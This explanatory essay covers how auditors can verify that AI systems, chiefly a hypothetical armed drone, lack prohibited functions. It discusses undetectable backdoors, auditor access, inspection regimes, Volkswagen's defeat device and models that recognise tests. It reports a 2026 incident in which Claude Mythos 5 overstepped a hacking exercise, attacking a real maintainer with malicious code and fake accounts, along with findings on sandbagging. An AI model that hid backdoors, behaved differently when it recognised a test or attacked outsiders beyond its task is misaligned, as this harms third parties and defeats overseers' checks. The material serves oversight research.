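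The black-box theorem applies to any classifier, but only against an auditor who can only send inputs and see outputs. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), it is enough to assume that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which nearly all of modern cryptography already requires. Under that assumption, even an auditor who can query both the original classifier and the backdoored one cannot find an input on which they differ. Someone who has seen inputs altered to trigger the backdoor also cannot produce a new one.

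The white-box theorem is stronger, since the auditor also gets the weights, the architecture and the training data. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of model. One uses "random Fourier features", which pass the input through randomly chosen waves before it reaches a simple classifier. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random units. The dishonest developer can follow the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and control only the random numbers the method uses. So an auditor who confirmed that the data and the method were correct would still miss the backdoor.

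Nobody has proved the assumptions behind the white-box theorem, though cryptographers have good reasons to believe them. For the first kind of model, the theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack exploits extra algebraic structure in some lattices, and that other findings in the same work strengthen the case for lattices without it. The theorem relies on unstructured lattices, so Anthropic's findings, if anything, support its assumption.

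The white-box theorem of 2022 does not cover modern image recognisers, which have many trained layers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* has since proved a result for deep networks that holds against any detector, regardless of computing power.

Detection methods do find many backdoors that attackers hid less carefully. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a backdoor cannot have this kind of protection if it enters a model only through the labels on its training examples, as when an outsider slips mislabelled pictures into a public collection. A training procedure that teaches a model to recognise a trigger from labelled examples is also a method for learning the trigger. An auditor with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure and reconstruct the trigger. In Kaneko's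 experiments on four language models, the defender could recover every trigger except those that were also too hard for the attacker to install.

This would help the drone's owner against a saboteur more than it would help an auditor against the owner. The owner can change the weights directly, without going through labels, and the auditor would first need examples of the trigger, which Kaneko assumes are available.

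A backdoor in the recogniser cannot fire a weapon whose firing circuit requires the operator to act, though it can put a misleading box on the screen. The danger is greater with a drone that is allowed to attack lorries without an operator, because a specific small change to the picture could make its recogniser classify a person as a lorry.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor might try to make any backdoor harmless without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered some ways of doing this in 2022. They showed that black-box backdoors can survive a little further training, so that method is not reliable. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger, but a developer who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger to withstand it.

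Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a better method for some tasks, which they compare to washing one's hands: it removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there were none. Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers, wrapping round at some limit like the hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u's cancel, so the answer should be x + y, although the program almost certainly never received the original question. The three steps are all correct more than half the time, so repeating the procedure with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

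The same idea can neutralise a backdoor, because the user never queries the model on the particular input whose answer an attacker has corrupted. The user needs no access to the weights, and the model only has to be accurate on average, which is easy to test. But the correct answers must follow a pattern that lets the user work out one of them from several others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the method works, for particular distributions of inputs, when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the answers to "is there a person in this picture?" follow such a pattern, and they seem unlikely to when the inputs are raw pixels.

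Where the method works, a rule could require the owner to run the model inside such a procedure, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor. The auditor would then need to check that the owner keeps using the procedure, which should be easier than searching the weights.

### Weighing a test that is sometimes wrong

In practice, most tests will pass some cheaters and flag some honest parties. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a party is cheating, given its test result. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of parties cheat, and that a test flags 60% of the cheaters and 10% of the honest parties. Among 1,000 parties there are 50 cheaters, of whom the test flags 30 and passes 20. It also flags 95 of the 950 honest parties and passes 855.

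P(cheating | flag) = 30 / (30 + 95) = 24%

P(cheating | pass) = 20 / (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%

A pass roughly halves the probability that a party is cheating, from 5% to 2.3%. A flag raises it almost fivefold, to 24%, so 76% of flagged parties are still honest. An inspectorate that treated every flag as proof would accuse about three honest parties for every cheater it caught, so it would do better to treat a flag as a reason to look more closely.

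Reducing false positives, the honest parties that the test flags, would do the most to make a flag more convincing. If the test flagged only 1% of honest parties instead of 10%, the probability that a flagged party is cheating would rise to 76%. If it still flagged 10% of them but caught every cheater, that probability would rise to only about 34%. A second test of the same quality would also help. If the two tests made their mistakes independently, a party flagged by both would be cheating with a probability of 65%. But two tests that search for triggers in the same way will probably miss the same ones.

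The 60% is also an average over cheaters of different skill. A party whose backdoor the test cannot detect is flagged 10% of the time, the same as an honest party. If every cheater had such a backdoor, a pass would leave the suspicion at 5%, where it was before the test.

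## What an auditor is allowed to see

An auditor can run tests like these only if the owner agrees or is legally required to allow them. The drone's owner might let the auditor fly it over a test range but keep the weights secret, or share the weights but withhold the software around them. Finding no prohibited function would mean something different in each case.

### Three levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the levels of access an owner can grant. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. For the drone, this means placing scenes in front of the camera, sending or jamming radio messages, and recording when the firing circuit closes. The auditor can work through a standard set of scenes, invent scenes that might provoke a violation, or borrow pictures that already fool a similar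 network.

White-box access also lets the auditor examine and alter the weights and activations. For example, the auditor can compute gradients, which training uses to adjust weights, for each pixel of a picture to find out whether brightening it would raise the score for "person". The auditor then changes all the pixels slightly to move the score in the desired direction, and repeats the process. This usually produces a picture that fools the network much faster than random tries would. The auditor can also look for particular concepts in the activations, or fine-tune the network on a few examples to see whether an ability that seemed absent comes back.

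With outside-the-box access, the auditor can examine code, training data, documents and logs, and talk to staff. Training pictures sorted by army uniform would suggest what the makers intended the system to do. The owner's test records would show which scenes it has already tried, so the auditor could concentrate on others.

Owners can also grant access between black-box and white-box. With grey-box access, the auditor sees a few internal numbers, such as the scores behind a decision. With what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, the auditor can run any procedure on the weights but cannot copy them.

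An auditor can have white-box access without outside-the-box access, or the reverse, so these levels don't form a strict order. For the drone, the code matters more than the weights, because the permitted and forbidden versions may differ only in the program around the network, which Casper and colleagues count as outside the box. If so, an auditor with only the weights could not tell the two versions apart.

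### How much access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, tend to miss backdoors, and cannot study the parts of a system separately. If the drone holds fire in every test, a black-box auditor cannot tell whether it is unable to choose a target or has chosen one and a filter is blocking that choice. The owner might be able to switch off the filter by changing one setting. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

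They also think that white-box access can provide some evidence of absence. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which it doesn't. But if no classifier can predict from the chatbot's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to users' politics. This would help less with the drone, whose recogniser has to represent people to do its permitted job.

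White-box access has limits too. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors stay hidden even from an auditor who has the weights. To test how much this access helps in practice, researchers have since had auditors with different access examine the same doctored model.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors should be guaranteed at least black-box access, partly because nobody can dispute where the evidence comes from. If a drone fires at a dummy while nobody is touching the operator's controls, it fired without an operator's command. If an auditor finds activations that look like a decision to attack, the owner can offer another interpretation. Black-box tests also work on any design, don't require the owner to reveal the weights or code, and cost less to repeat, which matters when every software update requires a new test.

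Cen and Alur concede that black-box tests cannot show what a developer intended, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur also accept that auditors will often need more than the minimum access, but doubt that auditors often need full access. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government report (NTIA, 2024), likewise concludes that the access required depends on the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to show that a system discriminates unlawfully, but judging what a malicious user could do with an advanced model may require much more.

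Cen and Alur also compare an audit to a trial, which starts from a legal presumption that one party must overturn. If a treaty presumes that the drone complies, the auditor needs evidence that it doesn't, so the owner gains by revealing little. If the owner must instead demonstrate compliance, withholding evidence weakens the owner's case. A rule on the burden of proof may therefore help an auditor as much as a rule on access.

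### What the owner stands to lose

Owners may refuse access for good or bad reasons, and an auditor often cannot tell which. Anyone with the drone's weights can calculate pictures that fool it. This is the auditor's best method for finding faults, but it is also the best way for an enemy to exploit them. An enemy who obtained the weights could print a pattern on jackets that makes the recogniser overlook the wearer. The weights would be easy to leak, because a file of a few million numbers takes seconds to copy.

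Companies worry that information shared with auditors could reach competitors or criminals. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Third parties need protection too. NTIA points out that testing a loan system for discrimination may require applicants' personal data. An auditor of the call centre would presumably want recordings of its staff.

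Casper and colleagues propose several ways to limit leaks. Auditors could develop their procedures on a mock version of the model, then send them to the developer's servers through a controlled interface, so the weights never leave those servers. Such an interface is hard to design because some results reveal more than they appear to. For example, the products of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct the weights. Auditors could instead work in a secure room at the developer's site, as nuclear inspectors do, or sign confidentiality agreements like those of financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors keep hiring them. That is a fair point about companies, but a confidentiality agreement would offer little protection between two hostile armies.

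Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site work but consider it unfeasible for now, so they concentrate on remote access. They group the technical measures into five categories. Input privacy hides the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the owner. Output privacy limits what the results can reveal. Input verification confirms that the owner supplied the real model, and output verification confirms that the results come from the agreed calculation. Flow governance determines who may approve each use of the data. The tools include secure enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a chip, and cryptographic methods with similar aims. Input verification matters most to an auditor who suspects cheating, because without it an owner could pass the tests by substituting a harmless model.

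There is no settled standard yet for how deep an audit should go. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", from a time-limited audit at level 1 to continuous verification that would withstand deception at level 4. According to the security blog RockCyber, the paper recommends level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. Arms control has to account for possible deception, so it would need something like level 4.

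The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large AI developers, describes outside assessments as a complement to a company's own safety work. Its report does not cover checks of legal compliance. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence institute RUSI, recommends a shared vocabulary for levels of access. It also urges governments and companies not to let security concerns block evaluations needed for safety.

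### What EU authorities can demand

In the European Union, national market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that checks toys and machinery, enforce the ban on inferring emotions at work. They do not need the owner's consent to get access. Under the EU's general law on product checks, they can demand documents and technical data, and can examine embedded software when this is necessary to judge compliance. They can also inspect premises unannounced, buy samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them.

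The AI Act gives authorities more access to "high-risk" systems, a list of sensitive uses that includes emotion recognition where it is lawful. Providers of these systems must give authorities full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data, as far as the authorities need it for their task. To get source code, an authority must show that it needs the code to assess whether a system meets the high-risk requirements, and that tests and audits based on the data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. While lobbying on the draft in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

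The source code clause refers to the requirements for high-risk systems and does not mention the prohibitions. An authority that suspects a call centre of scoring its employees' anger would therefore probably rely on the general product law. That law may well be enough, because most of the evidence the authority needs is not in the code.

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents from providers. It can also evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating serious risks across the EU. It may request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article granting this power does not mention weights, though the phrase seems broad enough to include them. Since 2 August 2026, the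 Commission has been able to enforce these powers with fines. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An evaluation of this kind would not reveal which employer uses a model on its staff. None of these powers would apply to the drone, because the AI Act excludes systems built exclusively for military purposes.

### Inspections that a state cannot refuse

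The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member state demand an inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries out these challenge inspections, and the accused state cannot refuse them. The organisation's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if it decides within 12 hours, by a three-quarters majority, that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

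The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It can then negotiate over the boundary of the site, but must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival. In the meantime, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it.

Once inspectors are inside, the state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, under rules called managed access. It can remove papers from offices, cover equipment and have the inspectors pick a random sample of buildings to enter instead of entering all of them. It can restrict chemical analysis to checking whether substances relevant to the convention are present. But a state that grants less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in some other way, which puts part of the burden of proof on the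 state.

This procedure would need large changes for AI. Four and a half days is not long to dismantle a chemical plant and clean up every trace, but a state could replace a drone's software in minutes, and inspectors watching the gate would not see the old software leave. Managed access also allows the state to log off and cover its computers, which may be the only things worth seeing in an AI inspection. Analysts have therefore suggested verification zones, in which inspectors get close access to a small part of a system and none to the rest.

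No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and 2025, so there is no record of how the procedure works against a state that is hiding something. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some violations.

### A yes or a no

Nuclear inspectors have an even harder secrecy problem. To confirm that a container holds a warhead, they can measure the energies of the gamma rays coming out of it, which reveal the materials inside. But a full measurement would also reveal details of the design, which the owner is not allowed to share with anyone, partly because they could help others build a bomb.

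An information barrier solves this by putting a computer between the detector and the inspector. The detector measures the warhead inside a sealed housing, the computer compares the measurement with limits both sides agreed on beforehand, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed such equipment for plutonium from weapons programmes. The equipment was meant to check that plutonium was present, that its mass exceeded an agreed minimum, and that its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was low enough for weapons-grade material. The two states never put the system into regular use.

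The hard part is building a box that both sides trust. The owner has to be sure that it leaks nothing, and so wants to examine or build it. The inspector has to be sure that the green light depends on the result of a real check and doesn't just come on whenever the box is switched on.

A barrier for the drone could be a sealed computer that loads the owner's software, runs it through the auditor's scenes and shows a green light if the software never fires without a command. This would hide the weights from the auditor and the scenes from the owner, who then couldn't prepare for them. The owner would still have to limit the number of questions, because k yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2ᵏ possibilities. For example, if the auditor can ask whether the drone recognises a person at any chosen distance, and the drone's recognition range is known to be under 1,024 metres, ten answers are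 enough to find that range to within a metre.

Software is also harder to check through an information barrier than plutonium is. Plutonium emits radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it, though shielding can weaken the signal. But a drone that performs a prohibited function only in response to a secret trigger would pass unless the agreed test happened to include that trigger.

### METR at Anthropic

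The nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, recently had unusually deep access to Anthropic but could publish only part of what it found. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. No rule prohibits that speedup, but the problem of access is the same. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews with staff and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. In the terms used here, METR's access was almost entirely outside the box.

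METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But the report also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

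Readers have mainly a benchmark index to go on. It rose 1.9 times as fast as before in METR's main analysis, between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast under other reasonable assumptions, and 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. These figures alone do not rule out that progress hardly accelerated. METR chose an estimate of about two partly because of evidence that outsiders cannot check, and still would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR reports that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

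The private material changed what METR could conclude. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of the same document that the factor exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of that time were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

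Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. This is worse for an auditor than a redaction, because the auditor still knows what was redacted. METR could report that the check had been dropped. It also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. An inspector with a treaty right to return would not have that worry.

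Redactions do not always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR's later question was about the speed of research, which is itself a commercial secret, so an honest answer was bound to touch on it. Whether a drone waits for its operator need not be a military secret, but the evidence, such as the code and the radio protocol, probably is.

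The terms of access can also be negotiated. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to an employee's, with company laptops and office space. The news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the company as giving up any veto over publication and limiting redactions to narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact anything not already public.

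For the drone, the strongest conclusions that each kind of access permits are these:

| Access | Strongest conclusion | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The drone fired without a command in a test; or, after n clean tests, it does so in fewer than about 3/n of situations like those tested | A secret trigger, or situations unlike the tests |
| White-box, network only | Searches guided by the weights, and fine-tuning, failed to make the network misidentify a target | A well-hidden backdoor, or anything in the program around the network |
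| Outside-the-box | In the code supplied, only an operator's message can close the firing circuit | The drone runs different code, or the documents are false |
| All three, on site | This version, with these settings, complies as far as current methods can tell | A backdoor beyond those methods, or the next update |
| Information barrier | The system passed the test that both sides agreed on | Anything the test leaves out, or a rigged box |
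| Redacted report, for its readers | An evaluator who saw the evidence reached this conclusion | The evaluator's judgement, which readers cannot check |

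## Tests of behaviour

An auditor with only black-box access can still put the drone in a situation where the prohibited function would change its behaviour, and record what it does. The obvious test is to cut the radio link, because the operator then can't choose the drone's targets.

### Cutting the link

Suppose the auditor puts three human-shaped dummies in a trench on a test range and warms them to body temperature, in case the drone has a heat camera. A recorder replaces the explosive and logs each time the firing circuit closes. The operator flies the drone towards the trench without selecting a target. Then the auditor jams the radio for a minute.

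If the drone dives at a dummy and the firing circuit closes, the software has probably picked the target. But the circuit might close whenever the link fails, so that an enemy can't capture the drone intact. To rule out explanations like this, the auditor needs controls, which are comparison runs that change the link, scene or command.

| Radio link | In the trench | Operator | A compliant drone | What a different result would mean |
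|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | Dummies | Selects nobody | Holds fire | The software may have selected a target |
| Working | Dummies | Selects nobody | Holds fire | The drone doesn't need a dead link to fire on its own |
| Cut | Sandbags | Selects nobody | Holds fire | The drone may be destroying itself, whoever is there |
| Working | Dummies | Selects one | Fires at that dummy | The drone or the recorder is broken, so holding fire in the other runs means nothing |

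Before the first flight, the auditor and the owner should write down what counts as a violation. They might agree that the drone violates the rule if the firing circuit closes while it is heading for a dummy that the operator never selected. If the operator selects the dummy on the left, the link fails, and the drone then hits that dummy, this would still be a semi-autonomous attack under the Pentagon's definitions, like that of a fire-and-forget missile. If the drone hits the dummy on the right instead, the owner will blame a tracking error. Unless both sides have agreed how to classify such cases, the owner can call any unfavourable result a malfunction, and a suspicious auditor can choose whichever definition produces a violation.

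The function may depend on details of the scene, so the auditor varies how long the link is down, the light, the drone's height and other factors. The version that makes its own choice after ten seconds without a link, for example, would pass any test that restored the link after eight. With six factors and five values for each, testing every combination would take 5⁶ = 15,625 flights. Changing one factor at a time from a standard scene takes only 25, but if that scene has a working link and daylight, these flights will miss a function that needs both a dead link and darkness. Changing two factors at once, in every possible way, would add 240 flights, which seems feasible with small drones.

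If the drone fires at an unselected dummy in even one of these flights, and the controls rule out other explanations, the auditor has proved that the function exists. If it holds fire in all 265, the auditor has shown only that this mode was inactive in these conditions. The dummies may not have looked human enough, or the mode may need a longer silence than anyone tried. The 3/n bound doesn't cover conditions the auditor never sampled, and all 265 flights took place on a test range. A drone with a satellite receiver can calculate its position to within a few metres, so the owner could add a few lines of code that disable the function at the range.

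### How Volkswagen's cars passed

Volkswagen's diesel cars had a prohibited function that switched itself off during official tests. It was a "defeat device", which American law forbids, meaning anything that makes a car's emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can expect in normal use, with exceptions such as starting the engine.

Those tests take place on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a car drives in place. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues) explains that the driver follows a published speed profile so that any independent laboratory can run the test fairly. The main American city cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Anyone who programs an engine therefore knows exactly how the test will go.

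The first good evidence came from road tests. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them over five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third mostly stayed within the limit, except on hilly rural roads. Yet the two worst cars passed the standard test on rollers at a California Air Resources Board (CARB) laboratory. The project received about $69,000 in funding, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

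The comparison was well controlled. The researchers had checked the cars for fault codes, laboratory results showed that the exhaust systems could work properly, and the third car showed that a diesel could mostly comply on the same roads. But the measurements didn't show why the other two failed. One of them had stayed under the limit on flat motorway with cruise control on, so a possible innocent explanation was that its exhaust system was too weak to cope with hills. The report didn't name the manufacturers, but the university later identified the two failing cars as Volkswagens in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

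Getting an explanation took almost sixteen more months. CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pressed Volkswagen, and company officials admitted in early September 2015 that the cars had a defeat device, according to CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the full emission controls on only during tests, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

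Contag and colleagues later found the mechanism in the engine software, using copies that Volkswagen supplied to repair shops and technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. The mechanism is labelled "acoustic condition" in those documents. When the engine starts at ordinary temperatures and air pressure, the software selects a clean mode. It then tracks time and distance and compares them with up to seven pairs of curves. Each pair marks the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered by that moment in one of the official tests. Once the car has gone outside the limits set by every pair at least once, the software switches to road mode.

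In road mode, the engine could feed less exhaust gas back into its intake, which produces more nitrogen oxides but less soot. New York's attorney general alleged that the motive was to protect the soot filter, which would otherwise have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use instead of the required 120,000.

Volkswagen's software treated every drive as a test until the car's movements ruled that out. A mistake therefore meant only that the car ran cleanly for longer on the road, whereas mistaking a test for ordinary driving could have exposed the whole scheme.

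Contag and colleagues also wrote a program that searches engine software for comparisons with such curves. It found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 versions. Four of these also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which does not need to turn when a car is tested on rollers. These four were apparently released in December 2014, when CARB was already investigating.

However, the program can find only devices of this type. The diesel Fiat 500X has no such curves, so the researchers had to find its device by hand. The car's software cleans one of the catalysts less often once the engine has run for 1,600 seconds, about as long as an official test. In the early 1990s, General Motors used an even simpler clue in its Cadillacs. The engine ran a dirtier fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, because official tests took place with it off.

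### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's test detector was written by programmers, so investigators could find it in the code. A large language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, which leaves no such code to find. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether stated or not, evaluation awareness. They can count how often a model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. They can also ask it afterwards what the task was for, although the question may suggest the answer. Neither method detects recognition that the model never puts into words, so researchers try to read that from the model's internal activations.

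In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether several models would misbehave in simulated scenarios that gave them the chance. The models acted as coding assistants inside an imaginary AI company, and the institute found no confirmed cases of them sabotaging safety research. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test less often than the older Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could tell tests from real use. So a model that rarely mentions tests may still be able to recognise them.

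If a model recognises that a situation is artificial, this can bias a test result in either direction. The model may behave better than usual if it treats the situation as a test of its conduct, or worse if it treats the people involved as simulated, since nobody would get hurt.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the institute gave several models a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left the real internet connected and turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted.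 At a rate of 9 in 43, an auditor who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

During the attack, the model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To test whether this explained its behaviour, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. The model continued from the edited summary while a simulator invented the responses to its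 commands, so nothing could reach the real internet. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

Adding facts about the victim changed Mythos 5's answers but didn't stop it from attacking. After about four edits, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section with the instruction DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25.

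An auditor who only interviewed the model would have been reassured. Its explanations were also unreliable. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 sometimes cited dates in 2026 as evidence that its environment was fake, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets the model finish its task, but they call their evidence relatively indirect.

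They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table compares these counts with the replay.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 exercises | In the replay | Main reason given for stopping in the exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Attacked most consistently | Practical obstacles |
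| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Left out of the main analysis | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Often attacked | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Often attacked | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Often attacked | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Often attacked | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Never attacked | Harmful or out of scope |
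| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Often attacked | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also showed much more awareness that they might be in a test. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its notes in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from recognising the test.

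GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite problem because it might hold back on the real internet, where its attacks would have real victims. In 89% of runs, it correctly wrote that the responses to its commands were fabricated. Still, its attacks exceeded its instructions even in the simulation, so they would violate a rule against doing so.

### When nothing comes out

Auditors can use elicitation, which means prompting or training a system to bring out behaviour it doesn't show by default. For example, UK AISI has tested models by starting them partway through an act of sabotage to see whether they carry on. Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, actively continued 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. With the drone, an auditor could start the software with a target already locked, or try every value in the settings file. An auditor with white-box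 access could also fine-tune the network.

The more an auditor changes a system to make it perform a prohibited function, the less the test shows about how the system behaves when its owner uses it. If a drone fires on its own only after the auditor has edited a setting, it may break a rule on capability but not one on function.

A failed attempt to elicit prohibited behaviour proves much less than a successful one. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in the 100 exercises, but it often went on attacking in the replay, which started with an attack already under way. An auditor who saw only the exercises might have cleared it. The main reason it gave for stopping in the exercises was that something stood in its way, so it might have gone further where attacking was easier. In 153 of its 200 runs, Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it can handle, and Järviniemi and colleagues think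 longer runs might have produced more violations. A model might also deliberately hold back during a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

An auditor's failure to elicit a prohibited function is stronger evidence that the function is absent when the elicitation methods are more reliable. Suppose 200 of 1,000 drone designs contain the function. If the methods reveal it in 90% of those, 20 of the 820 designs in which the auditor found nothing still contain it, or 2.4%. If the methods reveal it in only 30%, the figure is 140 of 940, or 15%, which is not much lower than the 20% the auditor started with. The auditor usually doesn't know the success rate and can estimate it only by trying the same methods on systems known to contain the function.

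### Testing without warning

A defender of behavioural tests can reply that a better test exposed Volkswagen. Researchers spent about $69,000 testing cars on ordinary roads and found what years of official testing had missed. Soon after sending Volkswagen a notice of violation, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding evaluations designed to look for defeat devices (Fleet Maintenance, *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*). In Europe, a working group was already preparing to make road tests part of the approval of new cars, according to ICCT (2014), a research organisation that had commissioned the American measurements.

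Realistic tests can also limit violations without catching anyone. Software that misbehaves only when it can rule out a test must comply whenever a test is possible. If a car could be tested on any road, for example, its software must keep emissions low on every road. Similarly, if auditors could pick drones from ordinary army units without notice and fly them in realistic exercises, the drones' software would have to suppress the prohibited function in any situation that resembled such an exercise. That would include a good deal of real combat, so the function would be less useful to its owner.

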